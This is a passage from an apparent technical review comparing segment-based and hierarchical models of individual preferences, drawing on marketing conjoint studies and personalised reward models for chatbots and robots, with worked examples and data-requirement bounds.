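A company can also define segments before it collects any answers, for example by age, gender or country. Everyone's segment is then known, so the program only has to fit one set of preferences to each segment. This is complete pooling within each segment, and it lets the program predict newcomers' preferences before they answer anything.

Segments are useful only if their members have similar preferences. Suppose the minority makes up 8% of men and 12% of women. Segments based on gender would have average weights of 0.53 and 0.47, so both would get nearly the same recommendations, which would serve the minority as badly as before. Segments based on answers can separate the minority because they do not depend on traits such as gender.

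In *Non-parametric clustering over user features and latent behavioral functions*, Lumbreras, Velcin and colleagues (2016) model the probability that a person belongs to a segment using how common the segment is and how well it matches both the person's characteristics and their behaviour. If a newcomer has a characteristic that is twice as common in the minority as in the majority, their probability of belonging to the minority rises from 10% to 18% before they answer any questions. Their answers can then raise or lower that probability.

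Lumbreras and colleagues tested the model on simulated members of an online forum. When one of its two data sources contained little information, the model did better than models that used only one source. It assumes that people in the same segment are alike in both characteristics and behaviour, which did not seem to be true in the real data that Houlsby and colleagues used.

### Two segments in the 90/10 population

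With a normal prior, the estimate for a minority member moved only slowly from the population mean of 0.5 towards their true weight of −1. A two-segment prior does better because it includes −1 as a possibility from the start.

A new person has odds of 1 to 9 of belonging to the minority. Each choice of B multiplies these odds by 0.73/0.34 ≈ 2.15, and each choice of A multiplies them by 0.27/0.66 ≈ 0.41. Three choices of B in a row raise the probability to 53%, but minority members sometimes choose A, so identifying them usually takes more answers. The log odds start at −2.20, and each answer from a minority member adds 0.32 on average, so the average evidence outweighs the prior after about seven answers.

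After 16 answers with an average amount of evidence, the probability is 95%, and the estimated weight is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 2/3 ≈ −0.91. For some minority members the probability is lower, because they happen to choose A unusually often. Averaged over all the answers a minority member might give, the probability after 16 answers is 80% and the estimate is −0.67. The earlier figures for the normal prior were also averages of this kind, so the figures in the table are directly comparable.

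| Answers | Average estimate for a minority member, normal prior | Average estimate, two segments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| 16 | −0.25 | −0.67 |
| 64 | −0.70 | −1.00 |

After four answers, the two priors give similar results, and both still point in the wrong direction. The segment model's advantage appears only after more answers. The comparison also favours segments, because the segment model is given the fact that the population contains exactly two kinds of people, along with what each kind prefers.

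Suppose someone with a weight of −2 joins. After about four answers, the minority segment is more likely, and the estimate moves towards −1. It never goes below −1, however many questions the person answers, because every estimate is a weighted average of −1 and +2/3. The model predicts that this person will choose A 27% of the time, but they choose it 12% of the time. With the normal prior, their estimate would be −0.75 after 16 answers and −1.5 after 64, and it would keep approaching −2.

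The model also misjudges people whose true weights fall between the two segments. With enough answers, it assigns a weight of +2/3 to everyone whose true weight is above about −0.16, and −1 to everyone below that. Someone who is completely indifferent, with a true weight of 0, is therefore given the majority's preferences. More answers raise the probability the model assigns to the best-fitting segment, even when neither segment fits well.

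### Letting the number of segments grow

A finite mixture model needs a value for K before fitting starts. A Dirichlet process is a prior that leaves the number of segments open. One way to describe it is the Chinese restaurant process, in which people enter a restaurant one at a time and choose a table. If n people are already seated, the next person

- joins a table with n_k people with probability n_k / (n + α)
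- starts a new table with probability α / (n + α)

Each table is a segment with its own preferences. If α is 1 and ten people sit at tables of seven and three, the next person has a 64% chance of joining the larger table, a 27% chance of joining the smaller one and a 9% chance of starting a new one. The number of tables keeps growing as more people arrive, but slowly. With α = 1, the expected number is about five for 100 people and about ten for 10,000.

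These probabilities apply before anyone answers. To fit the model, a program takes one person at a time out of their segment, calculates how well each existing segment would predict their answers, and multiplies this by the segment's restaurant probability. It then draws the person's next segment at random from the results. The draw can also create a new segment, which the program scores by averaging over the preferences that segment might have. After moving each person, the program updates the segments' preferences and starts again. In the 90/10 example, a group of people with weights near −2 could eventually get their own segment, but one such person would often remain with the minority because a new segment has such a low restaurant probability.

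In this process, large segments attract more people, which Lumbreras and colleagues describe as the rich getting richer. This makes sense for someone who has given few answers, because they probably do belong to a large group. It also means that a small group needs stronger evidence to become a segment. How much stronger depends partly on α, so the data alone do not determine the number of segments. Zhou and Brunskill estimate α along with the rest of the model.

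### Mixtures of Gaussian processes

Segments can have utility functions of any shape. *Learning Community-Based Preferences via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Abbasnejad, Sanner and colleagues, 2013) gives each segment, or "community", its own Gaussian process and uses a Dirichlet process to infer the number of segments.

Their program alternates between two steps. First, it pools the answers of each community's current members and fits a Gaussian process to them. Each community gets its own length-scales, so one community's utility can change sharply with engine size while another's barely changes. The program then reassigns people one by one, favouring communities that are large and that predict the person's answers well.

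The communities also make the calculation faster. Each Gaussian process covers only the options, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of users, whereas in Bonilla and colleagues' model it grows with the cube of that number. On the sushi data, predictions took 0.09 seconds instead of 2.1, with similar accuracy.

Abbasnejad and colleagues first tried the method on 60 simulated users from four communities. The users' answers contained no noise, and the method recovered all four communities exactly. They then asked 60 people in the United States to compare ten cars in every possible pair, and the method found seven communities. Members of one mostly chose automatic saloon cars with 2.5-litre engines, while members of another liked SUVs with the same features.

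Dividing 60 people into seven communities leaves fewer than nine in each on average, so a few people's choices could change the communities. The researchers also set α by hand. Their result shows that the method can describe these people as seven groups, but it is weak evidence that the wider population contains seven kinds of car buyer.

### Variation within segments

Two people in the same segment may still differ. A mixture of normals allows for this by giving each segment a mean and a variance instead of a single point. Allenby and colleagues developed a version for marketing in 1998. A person's estimate is then

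estimate = Σ q_k [m_k + B_k(y − m_k)]

Here q_k is the probability that the person belongs to segment k, m_k is the segment's mean, y is the estimate from the person's answers alone, and B_k is the weight on those answers. The expression in brackets is the shrinkage formula from the section on hierarchical priors, but it pulls the estimate towards the segment's mean instead of the population's.

Suppose each segment in the 90/10 population has a variance of 0.1 around its centre. With the same error variance as before (4 divided by the number of answers), the estimate for someone with a weight of −2 would average about −1.3 after 16 answers and −1.6 after 64. The single normal prior gave −0.75 and −1.5, and segments without variation could not give an estimate below −1. With the mixture, the majority soon has little influence on the person's estimate, which can still move away from the minority's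 centre.

The extra flexibility makes the model harder to fit. Chen, Iyengar and Iyengar describe three difficulties:

- The names of the segments are arbitrary, so a sampling program may swap segments 1 and 2 partway through. An average over its draws for "segment 1" then mixes both groups. Statisticians call this label switching.
- Bell curves can overlap so much that several of them describe what is really one lopsided group.
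- The amount of shrinkage depends partly on settings that the researcher chooses in advance, and these may not suit the data.

They found that the model did worse against their own method when people within a segment were very similar or when each person had answered few questions.

Their method divides the population first and models the variation afterwards. Each person i has individual taste weights β_i and a segment centre c_i. In the first stage, the program minimises

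prediction error + γ × (distance from each β_i to c_i) + λ × Σ θ_ij ‖c_i − c_j‖

The last term penalises differences between the centres of every pair of people, and θ_ij makes the penalty larger for pairs who looked similar in a preliminary analysis. People with equal centres form a segment, so the penalty must make some centres exactly equal. This requires leaving the size of the difference unsquared, because the pull of a squared penalty fades as two centres approach each other and they never become exactly equal. A larger λ produces fewer segments.

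In the second stage, the program fits a separate single-peaked prior within each segment of every candidate division. It chooses the division and the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation, which tests predictions on answers left out of the fitting. Nobody has to specify the number of segments, but the result still depends on which values of γ and λ the program tries.

### Segments in reward models for chatbots

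Researchers on chatbots adopted segments partly for practical reasons. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, suggest that adapting a language model to every individual may be impractical and propose one model per segment. Their clustering algorithm starts from features learned from everyone's comparisons. It then looks for the K reward functions that maximise

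Σ over people of [ max over segments k of Σ over the person's answers of log P_k(answer) ]

The inner maximum assigns each person to only one segment, the one whose reward function best predicts their answers. Park and colleagues also prove an error bound, which reflects a trade-off: adding segments leaves fewer people in each one but makes those people more similar.

They tested the algorithm on the five busiest annotators in the TL;DR summary data, using two segments and 5,373 training comparisons from each person. For one of the two language models, the segment-based reward functions were significantly more accurate than a single reward function when the program also retrained part of the network. The test shows the method can work with real annotators, but five people with thousands of answers each are very different from a large population in which most people answer a handful of questions.

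*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also used EM with firm assignment and a fixed number of segments. GPT-4 simulated 60 users, half with one set of preferences and half with another. After four rounds, the program had placed every user in the correct group. Because the two groups were the same size and had deliberately different preferences, the experiment does not show whether the method would find a small minority or a subtle disagreement.

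Chakraborty and colleagues trained one chatbot for both groups instead of a separate one for each. At each step, the program calculates the average reward each group would receive from the current chatbot, then updates the chatbot to raise the lowest average. In a test with one pair of groups, GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot to the original in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. A chatbot trained with a single reward function on equal amounts of data from both groups scored 56.0% and 52.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

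A problem with choosing the worst-off group this way is that adding a constant to all of one group's rewards could change which group appears worst off, even though it changes none of that group's predicted choices. A later method, MinMax-DPO, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, instead minimises the largest regret across groups. Regret is the gap between the best result a group could have had and the result it gets, so an added constant cancels out. The scale of each group's rewards still matters, because a group that answers more consistently will tend to have larger estimated rewards and so larger regrets.

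MinMax-DPO builds on EM-DPO, which estimates the segments and trains a language model for each at the same time. EM-DPO uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) objects that EM makes training considerably more complex and is not guaranteed to succeed, and that identifying the segments requires extra assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related argument from the developers of EM-DPO that pairwise comparisons alone may not be enough to separate groups, and that richer answers, such as a choice among three options, could help.

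*MPO* (2025) keeps MaxMin-RLHF's aim of serving the worst-off group but criticises that method's practical limitations. It proposes combining preferences after the main training.

If a segment temporarily contains only a few people, its reward function can fit their answers too closely, which disrupts the next round of assignments. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) addresses this by putting each person mainly in one segment but letting their answers count a little towards the others. This "leaky" update steadies small segments by pulling them towards everyone else, much as shrinkage does for individuals.

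A leak that protects a small segment from noise can also erase the preferences that made it different if the leak is too large. Suppose people count fully towards their own segment and 5% towards each of the others. In a population of 100, a segment of three people would receive the equivalent of 97 × 0.05 ≈ 4.9 people from outside, more than its own three members.

### Why use segments in practice?

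Dividing people into segments leaves developers with fewer models to train, test and update. In the robotics method, each segment's reward function produces one policy, which is the rule for choosing the robot's actions. A manufacturer with 10,000 customers and six segments would have six policies to check for safety instead of 10,000. Segments help less in systems with a shared reward basis, where each new user adds only a few weights, but those systems still have to turn the weights into suitable behaviour for each person.

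A short list of segments also makes it easier to help new users. In an approach Zhou and Brunskill call partial personalization, the system learns one recommendation policy for each segment from earlier users. When a new user arrives, it tries these policies and increasingly uses the ones that get the best responses, instead of learning that person's preferences from scratch. The gain is limited by how well the best of these policies suits the person.

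People can inspect segments more easily than thousands of individual estimates. Abbasnejad and colleagues could list each community's favourite cars and see which people belonged to it. An audiologist can explain three noise-reduction presets to a patient, who can listen to all of them and reject the one the program recommends. A chatbot developer could ask members of each segment whether a description of their preferences is accurate, or consult them before changing the model that serves them.

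Naming a segment can make it seem more uniform than it is. A label such as "prefers short replies" describes the segment's centre, but some members may be close to the boundary with another group. Keeping each person's membership probabilities alongside the label identifies these borderline members. It does not identify people like the one with a weight of −2, who have a high membership probability for a segment that fits them poorly. Finding them requires checking how well the segment predicts each member's own answers.

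## Which recovers individual preferences better, a shared prior or segments?

In direct comparisons, mostly from marketing research, segments have tended to recover individual preferences better when people fall into distinct groups and their answers are few or noisy. A hierarchical prior has tended to do better when members of the same group differ from each other and give enough reliable answers to reveal those differences.

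Nobody can observe a real person's utilities, so researchers usually test recovery on simulated people. They invent a population's preferences, generate its answers, fit each model to the answers and compare the estimates with the invented preferences. Simulations measure the error exactly, but only for the kind of population the researchers chose. For example, a population of a few groups of identical people suits segments by construction.

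### A simulation in which noise changed the winner

*Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) simulated 128 populations of 150 consumers, with two or three groups in each population. Every consumer rated 18 or 27 products, and each model estimated 13 weights per person from the ratings. Neither model fitted the populations exactly, because the segment model ignores differences within a group and the hierarchical model used a single bell curve as its prior even though there were several groups.

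The table shows each method's typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error. The noise level is the share of the variation in ratings due to random error.

| Populations | Segments | Hierarchical prior | Separate models | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.297 | 0.326 | 0.784 | 1.134 |
| 5% noise | 0.279 | 0.237 | 0.396 | 1.143 |
| 35% noise | 0.314 | 0.415 | 1.173 | 1.125 |
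| Similar groups | 0.287 | 0.268 | 0.557 | 0.789 |
| Dissimilar groups | 0.306 | 0.383 | 1.012 | 1.479 |
| Two groups | 0.283 | 0.295 | 0.756 | 1.042 |
| Three groups | 0.310 | 0.356 | 0.813 | 1.227 |

Segments and the hierarchical prior were both far more accurate than separate models for each person or one model that gave everybody the same weights. The two differed overall by 0.029, just below the 0.030 needed for statistical significance, and predicted held-back ratings about equally well. Separate models matched the ratings they were fitted to most closely, but much of what they matched was noise. With 35% noise, separate models recovered people's weights slightly less accurately than the model that gave everybody the same weights.

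The hierarchical prior recovered individual preferences better when there was little noise, and segments did better when there was a lot. Both differences were statistically significant. Andrews and colleagues write that they do not know why noise hurt the hierarchical prior so much, but the shrinkage formula may explain it.

A segment model that found every group's centre and put everyone in the right group would still miss each person's distance from the centre. In half of the populations, the weights had a variance of 0.05 within each group, so this unavoidable error was √0.05 ≈ 0.22. In the other half, the variance was 0.10 and the unavoidable error was 0.32. The segment model's actual errors were 0.26 and 0.33, so it had found the centres almost perfectly. Extra noise made little difference because each centre was an average over dozens of people.

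A hierarchical prior can do better than this because it also estimates how each person differs from the rest of their group. But its single bell curve has to be wide enough to cover all the groups, so it shrinks estimates only a little and leaves much of the noise in them.

For a single weight, let D be the variance between group centres and W the variance within groups. The variance across the whole population is then T = D + W. If each person's own estimate has an error variance of V, a hierarchical prior has an average squared error of TV/(T + V). A segment model that knows the centres and everyone's group has an average squared error of W. The hierarchical prior is therefore better when

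V < WT/D

Suppose D is 0.9 and W is 0.1. The hierarchical prior then beats segments only if V is below 0.11. If V is 4/n, as in the earlier examples, this takes more than 36 answers per person. If W is 0.2 instead, 17 answers are enough. These figures are somewhat too favourable to segments, because a real program also has to find the groups.

With several weights, the hierarchical prior does better than this calculation suggests. Two groups differ in one pattern, such as caring more about price and less about brand. The model can learn a covariance matrix in which people vary a lot along this pattern and little in other ways, so it strongly shrinks all other differences between people. A third group adds a second pattern that the model shrinks less, so more noise remains in the estimates. This may be why the hierarchical prior's error rose from 0.295 with two groups to 0.356 with three.

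Noise may also explain why segments did better than a shared prior when groups were dissimilar. Andrews and colleagues made groups dissimilar by doubling all the weights. Since they set noise as a share of the total variation, this also quadrupled the noise variance.

### What the average error leaves out

The segment model can only average its segments' weights, so its estimates for individuals covered too narrow a range. They spanned 2.0 units on average, compared with 2.9 for the hierarchical prior and 3.2 for the true weights. A company that wanted to know how many customers hardly care about price could therefore get a worse answer from the segment model, even where that model's average error was lower.

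In 16 further populations, everyone belonged to one group. The segment model's error was 0.268, barely better than the 0.274 of complete pooling, while a heavier-tailed version of the hierarchical prior had an error of 0.214. Segments help little when people differ by degrees around one typical set of preferences.

The number of segments was selected using a criterion that penalises extra ones. It matched the true number in 95 of the 144 populations and exceeded it in the other 49. Extra segments may still help recover individual preferences, because they can capture some of the variation within a group. Segments predicted better than separate models in this simulation, but no better in an earlier one that fixed the number of segments at the true value.

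### A larger simulation with a different winner

A mixture of normals, which shrinks each person towards the centre of their own group, should beat both approaches. In the one-weight example, its average squared error would be WV/(W + V), which is always lower than both W and TV/(T + V). This assumes the groups are already known.

In *Multimodal preference heterogeneity in choice-based conjoint analysis*, Goeken, Kurz and Steiner (2023) tested whether the advantage holds when the program has to learn the groups. They simulated 240 data sets of 600 respondents in two, three or four groups. Respondents chose among three to five products at a time instead of rating them, and each had 12, 27 or 48 weights.

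| Model | Typical error in the weights | True weights inside the model's 95% intervals | Data sets where it found the true number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical prior (one bell curve) | 1.650 | 75% | – |
| Segments | 2.159 | 1% | 82% |
| Complete pooling | 2.466 | 2% | – |
| Mixture of normals | 2.608 | 59% | 2% |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 3.091 | 62% | 14% |

The plain hierarchical prior had the lowest error, although it wrongly assumed a single peak in every data set. The bell curve is only a starting point for each person's estimate, so once people have answered enough questions, the estimates can cluster around several centres. In the examples that Goeken and colleagues plotted, the hierarchical prior's estimates closely matched the two or three true groups.

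All the models except complete pooling predicted about 83% of held-back choices correctly, despite their very different errors. One likely reason is that some models got the relative size of a person's weights right but the overall scale wrong. Suppose someone's utilities for two products are 2 and 1. A model that estimates 4 and 2 still predicts the right choice, but gives it a probability of 88% instead of 73%. Overestimating the scale matters little for a program that only picks the best option, but it makes the predicted probabilities overconfident.

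The scoring method may also have increased the mixtures' errors. Goeken and colleagues calculated the error for each posterior draw and averaged the results, so uncertainty about a person's weights counted as error. Andrews and colleagues scored only the best estimate for each person.

The segment model's intervals almost never contained an individual's true weight because they described only the uncertainty about each segment's centre. With 600 respondents, the model estimated the centres precisely, but most individuals' weights were some distance from them. Such intervals are therefore unreliable for a designer who needs to know how uncertain an individual estimate is.

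### Does knowing the number of groups change the ranking?

The mixture of normals used five or six groups in 85% of the data sets, although none contained more than four. When Goeken and colleagues gave it the true number, its error fell from 2.608 to 1.826, still above the hierarchical prior's 1.650. But it predicted 85.1% of held-back choices, compared with 83.2% for the hierarchical prior. The mixture's theoretical advantage was therefore small, and it disappeared when the program had to estimate the number of groups.

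Other ways of choosing the number of groups did not solve the problem. The best of them found the true number for the mixture of normals in 38% of data sets, but the accuracy of the estimates and predictions hardly changed. The segment model gave the true number much more often, in every data set with groups of equal size and in 63% of those with unequal groups.

Goeken and colleagues recommend using segments to find out which groups exist and the hierarchical prior to predict individuals' choices. They also suggest finding segments first and then fitting a hierarchical prior within some of them.

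### Why the simulations disagree

The two simulations differed in how similar the groups' preferences were. Andrews and colleagues drew each group's weights independently, so two groups could have nothing in common. Goeken and colleagues started from one set of weights between −5 and 5 and moved each group's weights up or down by about 1 or 2, so their groups tended to agree on what mattered most. The error from complete pooling was nearly four times that of segments in the first simulation, but only 14% higher in the second.

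People within a group also differed more in some of the newer data sets (a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.05), and there the hierarchical prior predicted utilities clearly better than the other models. With the smaller variance, segments and even complete pooling did almost as well. The hierarchical prior was also clearly better with 48 weights per person, but only slightly better with 12 or 27.

Separation between groups had different effects in the two studies. In the older simulation, segments beat the hierarchical prior when the groups were far apart but not when they were close together. In the newer one, segments predicted choices slightly better when the groups were close together and about equally well when they were far apart. Only the older study increased the noise along with the separation, which supports the idea that noise caused the segments' lead there.

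Goeken and colleagues also describe a 2004 study by Otter and colleagues in which segments did better when everyone in a group had identical preferences, and a continuous prior did better when preferences varied continuously. Segments also recovered weights and predicted choices better when each person had given few answers. The calculation for a single weight gives the same pattern, because fewer answers mean a larger V.

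The smallest groups made up a quarter of the population in one of the two larger simulations and about a fifth in the other. The hierarchical prior's good results are therefore little evidence of how well it would handle a much smaller minority, as in the earlier 90/10 example, where a single bell curve pulled the minority's estimates strongly towards the majority.

### What people's real choices show

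With real people, researchers can only count how many held-back choices each model predicts correctly. This shows which model suits people's actual preferences, but not whether its weights are right. In the newer simulation, models with very different errors in their weights predicted almost the same share of choices correctly.

*An approach to improve the predictive power of choice-based conjoint analysis* (Voleti, Srinivasan and Ghosh, 2016) compared the same kinds of model on eleven real data sets. The Dirichlet process mixture, which had the largest error in the simulation, predicted the most choices correctly in all eleven. According to Goeken and colleagues' summary, its hit rate was on average 5% higher than the plain hierarchical prior's. The hierarchical prior came second, 2% ahead of the mixture of normals and 3% ahead of segments.

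A study of tyre buyers suggests an explanation other than real people falling into groups that only the most flexible model can find. In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Choice Models* (2021), Goeken, Kurz and Steiner analysed the choices of 4,026 people in five European countries. Each person chose 15 times between three summer tyres and buying none, and the models estimated 44 weights per person.

The Dirichlet process mixture again predicted best, getting about 54% of held-back choices right. The plain hierarchical prior and the mixture of normals each got about 52%, and guessing would get 25%. But both mixtures ended up with a single group, so the 2-point advantage could not have come from finding segments.

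The Dirichlet process mixture predicted new choices better because it shrank people's estimates further towards the population mean than the other two models did. It matched only 74% of the choices used to fit it, compared with 81% for the hierarchical prior, which had fitted some of the noise in people's answers. The same may have happened in some of Voleti and colleagues' data sets, in which case their ranking would reflect the amount of shrinkage as well as the number of groups.

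The amount of shrinkage depends partly on settings that researchers choose before fitting the model. Goeken and colleagues used deliberately vague settings for the hierarchical prior on the tyre data, but for the later simulation they tried several and kept those that recovered the weights best. A hierarchical prior can therefore perform better than the alternative in one comparison and worse in another partly because of its settings. The 2-point gain from stronger shrinkage on the tyre data is similar in size to the average difference between the hierarchical prior and segments in Voleti and colleagues' study.

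The tyre study also tested whether knowing a person's country improves predictions. Average preferences differed somewhat between countries, but adding this information hardly changed the predictions. Segmenting these buyers by country would probably have helped little.

### Tests with reward models

Reward-model researchers have mostly compared segments with a single pooled model, not with a hierarchical prior. These comparisons can show that modelling differences between people helps, but not whether segments or a hierarchical prior would model them better.

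Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used data from 21 annotators of TL;DR summaries. They trained a language model to represent each annotator as a list of 16 numbers, split the annotators into two groups with similar lists, and trained a reward model for each group. The two models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everyone.

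These gains are small, and all three models were only slightly better than guessing. Single reward models in the studies described earlier predicted about 60% of choices on the same kind of data. The comparison also compares each group's accuracy with the pooled model's average accuracy across all annotators, so part of the difference could be because some annotators are easier to predict.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, ran a larger experiment using crowd workers' comparisons of short recordings of simulated robots, and varied how many workers supplied them. They trained a reward model with four components, called experts, and compared it with an otherwise identical model with only one. They then used each reward model to train robots and measured how well the robots performed.

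The number of annotators rose from 10 to 100 while the total number of comparisons stayed the same. With 10 annotators, the four-expert and single-expert models did about equally well. As annotators were added, the four-expert model's score hardly changed, while the single-expert model's score fell sharply. With 100 annotators, robots trained with four experts scored 84.3 on average across six movement tasks, compared with 77.4 for robots trained with one.

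Yuan and colleagues attribute the growing gap to disagreement between annotators, but their model sets each expert's weight from the robot's movement alone, regardless of who made the comparison. Two annotators with opposite tastes therefore get the same reward function, so the experts are not segments of people, and the model is a flexible form of complete pooling.

Another of their tests suggests protection against noise explains at least part of the gain. They reversed an extra 30% of the labels at random, which adds noise but no lasting differences between people. The four-expert model kept 88% of its original score, and the single-expert model kept 74%. Adding annotators may also have added both disagreement and noise, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The scores also measure how well a robot moves, not how accurately the model recovered anyone's preferences.

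### What simulated annotators can add

The robotics study described earlier, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, divided simulated users into segments. The users labelled short recordings of robots as good or bad. When each user gave only a few noisy labels, using one policy per segment scored higher than using a single shared policy on all three of the study's measures of overall welfare. It also did better than methods that adapted to each user.

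This agrees with the marketing simulations, in which segments did best when answers were noisy or few. However, the segment method also used everyone's unlabelled recordings to learn a common description of the robots' movements, so some of its advantage over the individual methods may come from that description rather than from the segments.

Language models can simulate more varied annotators, whose choices need not follow a simple formula. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) used a language model to simulate students who chose between answers from tutors with different teaching styles. Its method learns a mixture prior from earlier students and updates it as each new student makes 24 choices.

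The researchers measured how far the answers shown to each student fell short of the best ones available. Compared with showing random pairs of styles, the method removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable shortfall for new students and topics. That is a little over half the reduction a simple model of each student could have achieved if it had known the student's preferences from the start. These results show that a prior with several centres can help in short sessions, but not that it beats one with a single centre.

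Researchers can also use simulated annotators to create a population in which pooling cannot help. Puech and colleagues did this by shuffling the teaching-style labels separately for each student. One student's liking for worked examples then carries no information about what another student will like, so the test can show whether pooling does harm.

Two of the researchers checked how realistic the simulated choices were by reading the same student descriptions and judging 204 pairs of answers. The language model's choices matched one researcher's on 74.0% of pairs and the other's on 73.0%, while the two researchers matched each other on 69.6%. The model was about as good as a person at guessing what a described student would choose. Real students might choose differently from what the model or a person would guess, and might differ from each other in ways that no short description captures.

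## How many people, answers and segments does each approach need?

Answers from many people can establish what those people have in common, such as a shared reward basis or the preferences of a segment, but each person still has to answer enough questions to show how they differ from the rest. Several theorems describe these two requirements by bounding the error under stated assumptions. The bounds are usually conservative, so they are a better guide to how error changes with more data than to how much data to collect.

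### More raters or more answers from each?

Barreto and colleagues consider m raters, drawn at random from a population, who each make n comparisons. They score a model on each comparison by its loss, which is high when the model gave the rater's actual choice a low probability. They cap and rescale the loss so that it lies between 0 and 1. Their first result concerns how far a model's average loss on the collected data can be from its average loss across the whole population. For a model chosen before anyone looks at the data, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

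(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W, the within-person variance, is how much the loss varies across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. B, the between-person variance, is how much raters differ in their average loss. B is large if the model predicts some people well and others badly.

More answers per rater shrink W/n but don't change B, so with a fixed number of raters the limit never reaches zero, however many questions they answer. More raters reduce the whole expression, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. The sum W/n + B has the same form as T + s/n in the earlier formula for estimating a population mean.

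The table gives the limit for invented values of W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Answers from each | Total answers | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

For a fixed total number of answers, the limit is lowest when every rater answers once. Barreto and colleagues note that recruiting that many raters may not be feasible.

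This result is about measuring how well a given model performs, which is easier than finding a good one, so it does not imply that one answer per person is enough to learn individual preferences. It also allows the same person to be drawn more than once. In a population of 100 people, 10,000 draws would produce about 100 answers from each person, each linked to the person who gave it. In a population of millions, nearly all the raters would be different people, and a single answer gives very little information about someone's tastes.

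### When a model that ignores users needs less data

Training chooses the best-fitting model from a large family, and the larger the family, the more likely one of its models fits well by luck. Barreto and colleagues account for this in their second result by replacing g with ln(2M/δ), where M is roughly the number of meaningfully different models in the family. If the variances stay the same, the number of raters needed for a given limit is proportional to this logarithm.

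Suppose a family contains 1,000 models that ignore differences between users. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 10.6. For a family of a million models that distinguish between users, it is 17.5, which requires 65% more raters. But if each of 100 people could have any of the 1,000 models, independently of everyone else, the family would contain 1,000¹⁰⁰ combinations. The logarithm would be about 694, requiring about 65 times as many raters as the first family. A shared reward basis keeps the family much smaller by limiting how people's reward functions can differ.

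Extra models bring no benefit if everybody has the same preferences, and using them may require more data to reach the same accuracy. If people disagree, a model that doesn't distinguish between users will have some loss that more data can't remove.

Barreto and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which a player picks one of two replies and a randomly chosen user then says whether they prefer it. In the earlier example, 60% of answers favour A. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, a player who doesn't know the user does best by always picking A and succeeds 60% of the time, while a player who knows the user succeeds every time. If instead every person chooses A six times out of ten, both players succeed 60% of the time.

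### Tests with simulated raters

To test their reward-features model, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many words it repeated from the prompt. There were 8,192 possible users, and their answers contained no noise. The model had to learn useful features itself. In the standard set-up, it learned them from 60 raters and then adapted to 500 new users.

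With 32 learned features, the model correctly predicted 54.8% of a new user's choices after one answer, 58.9% after five, 70.5% after ten, 76.6% after 30 and 79.0% after 90. Most of the gain came within the first 30 answers, though the figure for 30 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

Accuracy also rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100. This agrees with the theory but does not test the advice to collect one answer per rater, because the researchers lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, which kept the number of examples per rater about the same.

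Another comparison suggests that a program should record who gave each answer from the start. Barreto and colleagues trained a reward model without that information, then refitted only its final layer to each new user. After ten answers, the refitted model predicted no better than the unadapted one, while the reward-features model was right about 70% of the time. They conclude that features learned from anonymous data had not captured the differences between users. But the refitted layer also had 1,024 weights per user, compared with 32 in the reward-features model, so it may have had too many to learn from ten answers.

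The last experiment used published reward models as stand-ins for people, eight on one data set and ten on another. Each took a turn as the new user and supplied 50 comparisons. The reward-features model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, the researchers kept only the comparisons on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority. Personalisation would probably help less on ordinary data, where people agree more often.

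### What each person still has to answer

In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) work out exactly how much other people's answers can reduce the number needed from each person in one kind of model. In this model, each person has an ideal point, such as a favourite colour, and prefers options closer to it. Everyone shares the same metric, a rule for how far apart two options are, but it is not known in advance.

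If d features describe each option, the metric has d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers and each ideal point has d. With ten features, that is 55 numbers for the metric and ten for each person. Someone answering alone would have to make at least 65 comparisons. A group can share the work of learning the metric:

| People | Fewest comparisons per person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 11 | 15 |
| 55 | 11 |
| Any number | Never below 10 |

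These minimums assume that each comparison reveals exactly how much closer one option is than the other. A real answer reveals only which option the person prefers, and may be wrong, so people would have to answer more questions. The questions must also be well chosen and cover at least 66 different options. Canal and colleagues prove separate error limits for noisy answers, which also improve when people share a metric.

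Reward models with shared features follow the same pattern. Park and colleagues prove that, if N people give n answers each, the reward that a person loses through estimation error is at most proportional to the square root of

(cost of learning the shared features) / (N × n) + (cost of learning the person's k weights) / n

Everyone's answers reduce the first term, but only the person's own answers reduce the second. The same holds for a newcomer who uses features learned from others. Park and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a multiple of √(k/n). Halving that loss takes four times as many answers from the person, however many other people have contributed.

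Sharing features across people can still greatly reduce the number of weights to learn. Suppose a pretrained network represents each reply as 4,096 numbers. Fitting a separate reward function for each of 1,000 people would require learning about 4.1 million weights. If five shared features are enough, the total falls to 25,480, with 4,096 × 5 weights for the features and 1,000 × 5 for the people.

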